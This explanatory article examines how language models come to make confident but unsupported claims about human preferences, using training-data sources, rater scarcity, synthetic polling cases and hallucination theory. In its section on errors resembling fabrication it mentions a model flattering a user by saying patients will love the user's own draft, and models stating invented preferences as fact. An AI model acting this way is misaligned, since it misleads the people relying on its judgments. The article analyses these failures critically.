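# Invented claims about human preferences when models learn from few human raters

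## Where a model's information about human preferences comes from

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are often used to judge what people prefer. A user may ask whether customers like short emails, a company may have a model pick the better of two advertisements on its customers' behalf, and developers have models grade other models' answers. The resulting statements and choices are preference claims. Much of a model's information about preferences comes from human raters, people whose judgments of model answers developers use in training. These raters are far fewer than the people who use the finished product. Cristina Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, contrasts a few thousand participants with billions of users. If neither the raters nor the rest of the training material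 supplied anything relevant to a question, the model may still give a confident answer, which is a fabricated preference claim.

Suppose a clinic in Estonia has two drafts of a message reminding patients over 70 about a check-up. One gives the date, time and room in formal language. The other opens with the patient's first name and explains why the check-up matters. The manager asks a model which message older Estonians would prefer. The best basis for an answer would be a trial or survey of such patients, and a model with a search tool might find one if one exists. Otherwise, the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

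### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, most of it from the internet. Some of that text is relevant to the clinic's question, including research on appointment reminders, advice columns for marketers, Estonian forum posts, and many stereotypes about old people. Nobody collected the text to describe preferences, and it covers some groups far more than others.

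A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering questions helpfully. The standard account of how developers turn such a model into an assistant is still *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, then trained the model to imitate those answers. An example answer shows what a good reply looks like, but it contains information about older Estonians' preferences only if its writer had some.

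The next source was comparisons, which are judgments that one of two answers to the same prompt is better. For each of 33,207 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine of the model's answers, which gave a comparison for every pair. The contractors were told to infer what the writer of the prompt wanted, so their judgments were second-hand even about that person, and one step further removed from the preferences of any third group. A 30-year-old contractor who ranked replies to the clinic manager would mostly be judging whether a reply looked clear, relevant and useful, which takes no knowledge of what people over 70 like to receive.

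OpenAI then trained a preference model (also called a reward model) on the comparisons. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score, and training raises the score for answers that raters preferred. The difference between two answers' scores gives the predicted odds that a rater would choose one over the other. The trained model scores any answer to any prompt, even if no rater ever judged anything similar.

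In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The preference model scored the answers, and training adjusted the assistant towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version trained on example answers. No human judged these answers, so the contractors' opinions influenced the assistant at this stage only through the preference model's generalisation from them.

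### Substitutes for human raters

Human comparisons are expensive. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on these methods, the researcher Nathan Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000 and says that many teams new to the work skip human data altogether. They often use AI feedback instead, which means comparisons or scores from a language model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists two widely used public datasets from 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 did the judging. If the clinic used a model to judge the two messages, the result would draw on what the model had already learned in training and would add no evidence from Estonian patients.

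Developers can also write down what they want. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers according to about ten short principles, then trained it on the rewrites. The new model produced pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and a language model used a principle to choose the better answer in each pair, which produced 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness. The researchers trained one preference model on these and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people supplied a little over 40% of the comparisons and none of those about harmlessness. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way. Anthropic has continued to use written principles, and in January 2026 it published a new constitution for its general-access Claude models, which it uses in training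 and which mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants. A written principle can direct a model to choose the more considerate reminder, but it doesn't contain information about which reminder a particular 75-year-old in Tartu finds considerate.

A newer method uses language models to write comparisons based on real people's survey answers. For *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used answers from 2,000 respondents to a large international values survey, 100 from each of 20 countries. Language models received each respondent's demographic profile and a group of their answers, invented a realistic request to a chatbot, and wrote one reply in keeping with the answers and one against them. This produced about 500,000 comparisons, some 250 per person, none of which the respondents saw. The comparisons kept much of the information in the survey answers. In a test with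 five countries, a simple classifier correctly identified a respondent's country 89% of the time from the survey answers and 78% of the time from the synthetic comparisons, compared with 20% for guessing. That is decent evidence about broad national values, but it is unclear whether it extends to the wording of a clinic message, since the survey asked about things like the importance of family and work.

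For some tasks, a program can check answers without anyone's opinion. It can test whether a sum is right or, in one of Lambert's examples, whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g. *RightDiff* (November 2026), a paper on training models to judge answers, takes part of its data from computer programs into which other researchers had deliberately put bugs. The repaired version counts as preferred and the broken one as rejected. Developers can make such pairs in bulk. For the clinic, a program could confirm only that a reminder fits in one text message and includes the date.

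### Three kinds of scarcity

Preference data can be scarce because few people supplied them, because each question received few judgments, or because the people and questions cover too narrow a range. A dataset can easily have one of these problems without the others, and any of them can be hard to notice when the total number of judgments is large.

| Dataset | People | Comparisons | Judgments per prompt | Counts from |
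|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | about 40 | rankings for 33,207 prompts | mostly one | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data (2022) | 115 | 169,352 | one | Zhang and colleagues (below) |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 | 27,172 | one | Zhang and colleagues (below) |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | over 6,400 | 40,476 | three to five | Wang and colleagues |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 3,603 | 233,319 | ten or more on 2,582 prompts | Zhang and colleagues (below) |
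| PLURAL (2026) | 2,000 survey respondents | about 500,000, machine-written | one respondent's survey answers | Agarwal and colleagues |

InstructGPT's human preference data came from about forty people. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, which make six to 36 pairs, so the 33,207 rankings contain somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, less any ties. Pairs from the same ranking overlap so heavily that the preference model overfitted when OpenAI treated them as independent examples, and the company had to feed in each ranking as a unit. Anthropic's data was even more concentrated. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that when the company chose which crowdworkers to keep, roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data.

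Having few raters is not always a problem. At OpenAI, a second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the original group did. OpenAI also split its raters into five groups and trained preference models on four at a time. These models predicted the choices of the excluded group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. So on many everyday requests, forty people may represent others like them fairly well. But the second group came from the same vendors as the first, so the test covered only people similar to the original raters. Of the 19 contractors who answered a demographic survey, about three quarters were under 35 and none was 65 or older.

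The number of judgments per question matters because a single judgment is unreliable. OpenAI's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. People are also inconsistent with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, collected 821 usable judgments from 87 participants. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and across 75 comparisons they picked the same side 68% of the time. That sample is small, but the result fits the other figures. With only one judgment per question, researchers can't tell a rater's passing mood from a real division among the public.

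Gathering more judgments helps only if the developer keeps the disagreements. For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA collected three to five judgments per item and kept the three closest to one another. If even those were far apart, it dropped the item because the item was probably too subjective or raters had missed something. This is sensible for coding questions, but on a question like the clinic's, a wide split might be the most useful finding, and this filter would discard it.

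*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) aimed to cover a wider range of people. In it, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, many on values or controversial subjects, and the dataset links every rating to a profile of the rater. *PRISM-X* (2026), which reuses the data, says that few datasets have what is needed to learn individual preferences. But PRISM includes only English speakers, and its participants are disproportionately white, Western and educated. Older Estonians who read English well enough to take part in paid online studies are probably not typical of the clinic's patients. HelpSteer3-Preference has raters from 77 countries and regions and prompts in 13 languages besides English, but not Estonian.

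Coverage also depends on which answers raters see. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, on which of several replies to everyday chatbot requests they preferred. They then gave the same requests to 21 language models. People's choices varied widely between secular and traditional values, and between self-expression and security. The models' English replies clustered around secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of the human preferences. A rater who wants a reply that none of the models wrote can't choose it. Four standard training methods barely shifted a model towards a given set of values when the researchers reused PRISM's original replies, relabelled by a judge model to favour those values. Replies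 that a single model had written to differ from one another worked far better, and the researchers built their own dataset, Community Alignment, around such replies. Similarly, if every draft that the clinic's raters see is chatty and uses first names, adding more raters won't reveal a preference for formality.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic published their counts in 2022. Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data is unknown for the newest models. He adds that as of 2026 no open model (one whose weights anyone can download) comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer collections are the largest recent human datasets released for models.

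Anthropic publishes the behaviour it is aiming for in its constitution, and OpenAI does so in its Model Spec. The steps between such a document and the finished model are much harder to see. Lambert notes in his lecture slides *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that laboratories normally don't release their detailed instructions to raters. OpenAI released the ones for InstructGPT and later deleted them. Lambert calls the link from data to behaviour largely unaudited, and his list of open questions includes who the raters are and whether their disagreement is noise or signal.

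Academic papers disclose more about their data, but a list of sources does not always show how much of it came from people. The training pool for *RightDiff* holds about 109,000 comparisons from four public sources. People judged the comparisons in one of them, HelpSteer3-Preference, while the pairs of computer programs were judged automatically. The largest source is a collection of about 80,000 comparisons from Skywork. Wang and colleagues point out that it merges older datasets, some judged by people and some by language models.

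## What counts as a fabricated claim about preferences

A claim about preferences is fabricated if the model presents it as known when nothing available to the model supports it as strongly as stated. The available material includes the model's training data, the current conversation and any documents it looks up. If the clinic manager's model replies "Older Estonians prefer formal reminders", deciding whether the claim is fabricated means checking both whether this material supports it as stated and whether the model presents it as known.

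Information supports a claim to the extent that it would be less likely to exist if the claim were false. One test is to imagine that Estonians over 70 prefer the chatty draft and ask whether any information available to the model would be different. A trial of reminders in Tartu would have had a different result, and pensioners on Estonian forums might have complained about stiff official letters. English-language marketing advice about "seniors" would be the same, so it supports the claim only to the extent that older people in different countries share tastes.

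Evidence can support a claim to different degrees. Studies of older Finns might justify saying that formal wording is a reasonable first guess for Estonia, but not that 73% of older Estonians prefer it. A model that makes clear it is guessing has not fabricated a claim, even if the guess is poor.

A claim about preferences is fabricated if it isn't based on evidence, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. *Synthetic everything is warping America* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that the polling firm Median Strategies admitted in August 2026 to faking surveys in two elections. One fake survey put Francesca Hong 23 points ahead of David Crowley in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, which Crowley won by half a point. A language model can produce an equally baseless number without anyone intending to mislead.

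The Wisconsin poll would have been just as fabricated if Hong had won by 23 points. Likewise, a model that tells the clinic manager that 73% of patients prefer formality has fabricated the figure even if a later survey finds exactly 73%. A claim can also be wrong without being fabricated. Suppose the clinic surveys 1,000 randomly chosen patients and 52% pick the formal draft, while the true share among all patients is 49%. Errors of up to three points are normal for a sample of that size. A model that cites the survey and says a slight majority seems to prefer formality is mistaken, but the survey supports its claim. Identifying fabrications therefore requires knowing what evidence the model had, because checking its claims against the truth only finds errors.

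### Whose preference, and in what form

A preference claim can be about the user, a named group, people in general or the raters who supplied the training data. "You like short answers" is true if this user would usually choose the shorter of two otherwise similar answers. Whether a claim about older Estonians is true depends on who counts as older and whether the group includes, say, Russian speakers in Narva. Claims about people in general are the hardest to assess, because tastes vary and speakers rarely say which population they mean. Anyone with access to the training data could check a claim about the raters against their recorded choices.

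Models and their users can easily turn a claim about one group into a claim about another. For example, a preference model's high score for the formal draft is at best evidence about people similar to its raters. If the manager reads it as evidence about older Estonians, he or she is making a claim about a different group without any additional evidence.

The form of a claim also affects what would make it true.

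| Form | Example | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|
| Bare generalisation | "Older Estonians prefer formal reminders" | A clear majority would choose formal wording over the alternative in question |
| Percentage | "70% of them prefer the formal draft" | About 70% of a defined group would choose it over the other draft |
| Cited survey | "A 2024 survey found that 70% prefer it" | The survey exists, asked this group this question and got this result |
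| Verdict | The model picks the formal draft on patients' behalf | Patients would pick it too |
| Reason | "They find first names disrespectful" | They do find them disrespectful, and this affects their choice |

A citation to a survey that never took place is false even if the percentage it gives happens to be right. A claim about why people prefer an option needs more evidence than a claim about which option they prefer. For example, patients might choose a formal draft only because it puts the appointment time first.

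Verdicts are hard to classify because they often contain no words that could express doubt. If a developer's format allows only "A" or "B", the output looks the same whether the model had strong evidence or none. The verdict counts as a claim presented as known if the system then records it as an ordinary preference, with no mark of uncertainty. A "can't tell" option would let the model abstain.

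### Errors that resemble fabrication

Sampling error arises because a survey reaches only some of the people it describes. It shrinks as more people answer, and statisticians can estimate its size. If nobody answered, there is no sampling error to estimate. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026), a policy statement from a site that averages election polls, applies this to synthetic respondents, language models prompted to answer a survey as people matching given descriptions would. Generating 50,000 of them instead of 500 adds no information about the public. Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* makes a similar complaint about Aaru, a company that sells such simulations. After the 2024 US election, one of its founders described its forecasts as within the margin of error, a term that has no meaning for a sample of AI agents.

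A stereotype treats all members of a group as alike, and it can start from good data. If 60% of patients over 70 prefer formality and a model treats every one of them as preferring it, the model has overgeneralised from a real finding. A model can also invent a preference that matches no stereotype, such as Estonians liking reminders on Tuesdays. The two problems overlap when a model fills a gap in its evidence with a stereotype. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a study for the Pew Research Center, Smith (2026) found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. Filling gaps with stereotypes may be part of the reason.

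A model may also present its own leanings as everyone's. Zhang and colleagues, for example, found a secular leaning. If a model tells a developer that people prefer secular replies because it would pick them itself, the claim is fabricated unless the model also has evidence about people. Flattery depends on the listener, so if the manager wrote the chatty draft, a model might please the manager by saying that patients will love it. Telling the model that a rival clinic wrote the draft would help expose this. But a model can just as easily invent a preference that the manager doesn't want to hear.

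An openly labelled simulation doesn't count as fabrication. A company could tell the clinic that its model predicts 70% of patients would choose the formal draft, and that its predictions on similar questions have been off by seven points on average. The clinic would then know what kind of evidence it had and roughly how far to trust it. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the leading association of survey researchers in the United States, now requires such labels. Under its *Code of Ethics* (2026), AI-generated responses are not research participants, studies of public opinion must identify them, and words such as "poll" and "survey" imply that the data came mainly from people.

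### The Axios story

In March 2026 the nonprofit Heartland Forward published its *Maternal Health Poll*, about deaths in pregnancy and childbirth in the United States. The report calls the work a poll, gives percentages of "Americans" and "respondents", and says that 88% consider these deaths a serious problem. The last section explains that Aaru simulated thousands of individuals using demographic and behavioural data. It also says that this method, unlike polling, isn't subject to factors such as bias.

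On March 19, the news site Axios reported the results as findings about what people think, without saying that the people were simulated. It later identified Aaru as an AI simulation research firm and added an editor's note about the change. The corrected version, Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026), still says the findings show that most people trust their own doctors and nurses. Heartland Forward's document gives 52.6% for physicians and 52.1% for nurses as trusted messengers on maternal health, which is different from people trusting their own doctor. A local story on March 31, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026), attributed the 88% to the nonprofit and did not mention simulation.

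Both the original document and the first Axios story present the figures as known. Whether the figures lack support is harder to judge, because Aaru used real data about people and its simulation may be good at predicting some opinions. Aaru has published one relevant test, a simulation of a survey of wealthy investors by the consulting firm EY. It reports that its results differed from the real answers by an average of 7.1 percentage points per question. If its errors on health questions are similar, the 88% figure is decent evidence that most Americans see a serious problem, but 52.6% is too close to half to show that a majority trust physicians, and the decimal place is meaningless. Unless Aaru has evidence of much smaller errors on such questions, the majority claim meets both conditions for fabrication. Adding the firm's line of business helps readers but doesn't supply the missing support.

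This still differs from what Median Strategies did. When AAPOR condemned made-up polling data, it stressed that no individuals had responded to any questions. Nobody answered Aaru's questions either, but Aaru ran a model that could in principle be tested, whereas an invented poll has no method to test. Aaru also disclosed that it had used a model, though late in the document.

### What people say and what they do

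Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from choices. Aaru's test on the EY survey shows how far the two can differ. In Roytburg (2026), *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients*, Aaru co-founder Ned Koh says that 82% of respondents said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died. Koh put actual retention at 20% to 30% and explained the gap by saying, "People lie." Aaru's simulated respondents, generated without access to the survey's results, gave a figure of roughly 40%, which by his account was closer to actual retention than the survey's figure.

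Koh is selling the simulation, and the other main account comes from EY, Aaru's partner. EY's *How AI simulation accelerates growth in wealth and asset management* gives the simulated figure as 43% and attributes the 20% to 30% to "industry studies". Other sources give different figures. According to InvestmentNews' *Advisors face 'existential' threat as $84 trillion wealth transfer reshapes client loyalties*, advisers report keeping the assets in about half of cases when children or other heirs inherit, and 45% of investors worldwide intend to stay. The Star's *Heirs want continuity in wealth advisory, says study* (2026) reports a survey by the bank UBS in which 51% of heirs preferred to continue. In Money Management's *Wealth managers face imminent 'flight risk' of next-gen clients and advisers*, 81% said they would probably switch, almost the reverse of EY's result. These surveys covered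 different people and used different questions, so none of them establishes what heirs in general want.

None of the three figures in Koh's story directly measures the preference. The 82% is people's forecast of their own behaviour, because the survey asked how likely they were to use the same adviser. EY (2025) splits it into 34% who said "very likely" and 48% who said "somewhat likely", and warns that actual retention is rarely so high. Counting only the "very likely" answers would put the survey closer to 20% to 30% than the simulation was. That would mean choosing the measure after seeing the answer, but the case for the simulation has the same weakness. EY had asked Aaru to recreate the survey, and on this question the simulation missed by 39 points. It looks like a success only if it is judged against behaviour instead of survey answers. Silver Bulletin points out that the comparison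 involved no advance prediction.

Aaru offers sensible reasons why people might overstate their loyalty. The question, which came from the wealth-management industry, required them to imagine a parent's death, possibly 10 or 20 years away. But retention is also an imperfect measure of preference. In EY's survey, 36% of heirs expected to spend some of the inheritance on property, and people who like their adviser can still withdraw money to buy a house. A similar problem affects a second example from EY, the contrast between the 69% of people who said they preferred a single financial provider and the 33% of wealthy individuals who use only one adviser. People may well prefer one provider but use several because no single firm offers everything they need.

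The survey supports the claim that 82% of respondents considered themselves at least somewhat likely to stay. Good retention data would show how many heirs stay. Neither supports the claim that "heirs prefer to keep their parents' adviser" unless the speaker says what "prefer" means.

Similar difficulties arise when people judge chatbots. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses data from 1,396 participants in PRISM, the dataset of Kirk and colleagues. Participants first said how important seven qualities, such as safety and factual accuracy, were to them, then rated 29,347 replies. The researchers measured each quality by a feature of the text, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety. On average, people's stated priorities had no detectable effect on how much they rewarded the matching features. But people who gave a quality high priority tended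 to favour models that other participants perceived as strong on it. So the same people can look consistent or inconsistent depending on how researchers measure the qualities they said they wanted.

Length had the strongest association with ratings, although the initial survey hadn't asked about it. A reply one standard deviation longer than the alternatives scored about 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, other measured features being equal. Participants also perceived longer replies as more factual and informative, so their choices alone can't separate the effect of length from that of perceived accuracy. If a model attributes the choice of a long reply to its accuracy, it may describe people's impression correctly but miss that length helped create it.

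The study is also relevant to claims about individual users. Participants had a median of six conversations each, and the best sources of personal information improved predictions of which reply a person would prefer by only 0.13 percentage points, from a baseline of 65.8%. Explicit requests were more informative about the feature they mentioned. People who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in later conversations. A model therefore has some basis for saying that a user likes brevity if the user has asked for it, but usually little basis for a detailed profile after a few conversations. The replies came from 2023 models in short sessions, so longer histories might support more detailed claims.

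### When there may be no preference to report

People may often have no preference for a claim to match, though the idea of a fabricated preference claim seems to assume that they do. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that on several issues, people who answered the same question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) explains that people without an opinion may answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

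In other cases people care about something relevant but form a preference only when asked. Psychologists call these constructed preferences. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that people can choose A over B and then give B the higher value when asked to put a number on each. Constructed preferences can also depend on wording, order and whatever comes to mind, so two careful surveys can get different answers even if neither contains a mistake.

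A patient who has never thought about appointment reminders might pick the formal draft today and the chatty one next week. She would then have no lasting preference for formality, but it could still be true, and well supported, that 60% of patients chose the formal draft when they saw both on paper. Because preferences can be unstable, there are limits to what a claim can reasonably say, and many claims should mention how people were asked. Claims with evidence are still better supported than claims without it. "Older patients don't care either way" is also a preference claim, and a model can fabricate it as easily as any other.

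A large dataset can also fail to support a claim if its answers don't reflect preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for PRISM participants who had rated an identical exchange more than once. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to a greeting at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, calling 25 non-attitudes and 14 constructed preferences. These shares apply only to inconsistent ratings. The classification also relied partly on the researchers' view of whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about, so it is weak evidence about what the raters were thinking.

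For a second test, the researchers used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which raters in the United States scored how harmful English prompts were. When the same rater scored two prompts that they judged equivalent, the scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. Most judgments were therefore fairly stable, even on a difficult subject, but a substantial minority changed a lot.

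In the paper's best-known result, removing the more inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. More consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency wasn't just random noise that would cancel out. A simulation in an appendix repeatedly drew five raters per prompt. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Some changes in both cases are to be expected when five people decide a close question.

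The measure of inconsistency in this part of the study is also debatable. The researchers grouped prompts by theme and compared how much a rater's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. A rater with a clear and stable view could look inconsistent by giving 10 to a mild question about drugs and 90 to a dangerous one. Removing such raters would discard real preferences along with the non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters this way would produce a better preference model.

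## The statistical argument that missing data leads to guessing

Researchers have a well-developed theory of why language models confidently state falsehoods, which the field calls hallucinations. Applied to preferences, the theory gives an argument with three premises:

1. Some facts about what people prefer appear rarely or never in a model's training data.
2. The model can't infer these facts from the data it does have.
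3. Training and testing reward an answer more than an admission of ignorance.

If all three premises are true, a model will guess when someone asks about one of these preferences. The premise about rare facts is the easiest to accept, because there are so many possible questions. Dividing people by 50 countries, five age bands and two sexes gives 500 groups. Asking each group about 1,000 topics, from appointment reminders to funeral music, gives 500,000 possible facts, and it is safe to assume that nobody has written about most of them. The other two premises are more doubtful, partly because researchers developed the theory for facts like birthdays, which differ from preferences in important ways.

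### Generating statements and checking them

The theory goes back to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version, which compares generating true statements with telling true statements from false ones.

The argument starts with a set of statements about people's birthdays. Half are true and come from the same sources as the training data. The other half are false, picked at random from all the possible false ones. Any language model can be used to sort them into true and false, because it assigns a probability to every statement it could write. A statement counts as true if its probability is above one divided by the number of possible false statements.

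Suppose the model never learned the birthdays behind 20% of the true statements people make, so those statements fall below the cutoff. They make up 10% of the pile, and the sorting wrongly marks them as false. Now let the model write its own statements. If its probabilities match real text overall, about 20% of what it writes will also come from below the cutoff. Nearly all of that will be false, because each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones. The rate of false statements is therefore about twice the sorting error. In general:

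false statements ≥ 2 × sorting error − (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − calibration error

This holds for language models of any architecture, even if the training data contains no falsehoods. Real training data contains many, which would add further errors.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. The theory requires only that the model produce statements above the cutoff about as often as real text does. Pretraining usually achieves this, because if a model gave too much probability to everything above the cutoff, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, and training makes this kind of adjustment. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found that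 it was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

A calibrated model can still sound certain about something it has no information on. If it knows nothing about a person's birthday, it should give each date a probability of 1/365. But if it answers "Her birthday is 4 March", the sentence doesn't show how low that probability was. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

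With preferences, a probability can also mean two things. A model might give 60% to "formal" because 60% of older Estonians prefer formal reminders, or because it has only weak evidence about which draft the majority prefers. More human data would remove the model's ignorance in the second case, but would only describe the disagreement among people in the first. The theory's main bound is about ignorance, since it assumes that each question has a single right answer.

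### Facts that appear only once

A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how often facts missing from a model's training data will come up, even though nobody can count those facts directly. If we remove one record from the data at random, its fact will be missing from the remaining records only when that fact appeared exactly once. The share of records whose fact appears exactly once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next record will contain a new fact.

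Kalai and Vempala applied this to what they call arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from any pattern. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may well have memorised the birthdays it saw once, but their number indicates how many others it never saw.

The version in Kalai and colleagues covers questions with answers, and allows for training text that sometimes says "I don't know". With 99% probability:

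error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − calibration error

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, *w* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and *N* is the number of training examples. For birthdays, *w* is 364. With 100 million examples and *s* at 20%, the two middle terms subtract about two percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong at least 18% of the time. With 33,207 examples, the number of rankings OpenAI collected for InstructGPT, the sample-size term alone subtracts 53 points. The formula is therefore useful for pretraining on huge amounts of text but guarantees little about a typical set of human comparisons.

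The theory also predicts that models should get facts right when those facts appear repeatedly in training data. Country capitals do, and models rarely get them wrong. Academic papers usually appear several times too, in other papers' references and on their authors' web pages, so Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for models to invent references. Models invented them anyway, so something other than scarcity can also cause fabrication.

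Simulations support the link with scarcity. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that Miao and Kearns varied how much of the training data was new and found that hallucinations changed as the theory predicts. Miao and Kearns also deliberately made models less calibrated by giving some training examples extra weight, which reduced hallucinations by up to 40%, according to *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026). But the same paper finds that poor calibration increases hallucinations when it comes from differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model can learn from any single record. Both results are consistent with the theory, which only sets a minimum hallucination rate for calibrated models.

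### An example with groups and questions

Suppose there are 100 groups of people and 50 questions about preferences, which makes 5,000 pairs such as "older Estonians, reminder style". The training data contains 1,000 statements, each giving the right answer for one pair. Of these, 800 are about the same 100 popular pairs, and the other 200 are each about a pair that appears only once. Those 200 are 20% of the statements, so about 20% of further statements from the same sources should be about pairs the model has never seen.

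Now assume the model has memorised all its training data, can't infer anything beyond it, and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its error rate then depends on how many answers are possible and which pairs users ask about.

| Possible answers | Errors on unseen pairs | Errors if users ask about the pairs people write about | Errors if users ask about all pairs equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 19.8% | 93% |
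| 10 | 90% | 18% | 85% |
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 47% |

The last column is much higher because the data covers only 300 of the 5,000 pairs, which leaves 94% unseen. The estimate from facts seen once applies only to the pairs that people tend to write about. Kalai and colleagues make the same simplification and note that errors may be more frequent when users' questions differ from the training data. This matters for small groups, since a clinic in Tartu has as much reason to ask about its patients as a clinic in Texas does, but far less has been written in English about patients in Tartu.

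### Questions with only two answers

A choice between two drafts has only one wrong answer per question, as in the bottom row of the table, so the term 2/*w* equals 2, or 200 percentage points, and the bound guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate at about half the share of facts seen once, which is 10% in the example.

A separate result, which doesn't depend on calibration, covers questions with exactly one right answer and no option to abstain. If there are *C* options, the error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/*C*) times the sorting error at the best cutoff. For two options, the multiplier is 1. A model with no relevant information can't sort right answers from wrong ones better than chance, so it will be wrong on at least half of the two-option questions. If it has enough information to sort 70% of the answers correctly, the minimum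 falls to 30%.

A bound on errors also understates how much a model fabricates, since a lucky guess presented as knowledge is still a fabrication. In the example, a model choosing between two answers would get 10% of questions wrong but give unsupported answers to 20%.

The form of the claim also matters. "Older Estonians prefer the formal draft" has one alternative, while "73% of older Estonians prefer the formal draft" has about a hundred. A made-up percentage, or a made-up survey with a year and a sample size, is therefore much more like a made-up birthday. The comparison is imperfect because 73% is a useful answer if the truth is 71%, whereas the theory counts all wrong answers as equally bad.

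### Preferences follow patterns

The bigger problem for the argument is that preferences are often predictable. People who like formal letters from their bank probably also like them from their clinic, and Estonians may share some tastes with Finns. By contrast, knowing a hundred people's birthdays doesn't help anyone guess the next person's.

Kalai and Vempala recognized this problem. Their standard example is a sentence saying who ate what, when, where and why. The simplest form of their bound assumes that all the facts missing from the training data are equally likely to be true. If someone eats the same lunch in the same place every day, that assumption fails, and a model can learn the habit. They write that their example could include people's preferences, but that with many "predictable eaters" the bound would become useless and models might hallucinate less. One term in their formula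 weakens the bound more as the likeliest unseen fact becomes more probable relative to the average unseen fact.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, replaced calibration with a simpler property they call innovation, the probability that a model outputs a statement that isn't in its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, they prove that a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. They also prove that more data alone can't eliminate hallucination in a model that keeps innovating. But their proof still assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A model that infers Estonians' tastes from Finns' is innovating in this sense, and that assumption rules out the possibility that Finns' tastes make some unseen statements about Estonians more likely to be true than others.

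So the second premise is too strong, and experiments are needed to show how well models infer preferences. A weaker premise may be enough for the argument, however. Suppose patterns in other countries give a model a 70% chance of being right about which draft older Estonians prefer. That would justify writing that they probably prefer the formal one, but not presenting this as a known fact. A pretrained model that generates answers in proportion to its probabilities would be less accurate still. It would output "formal" 70% of the time and "chatty" 30% of the time, and could word either answer as a fact, but it would be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

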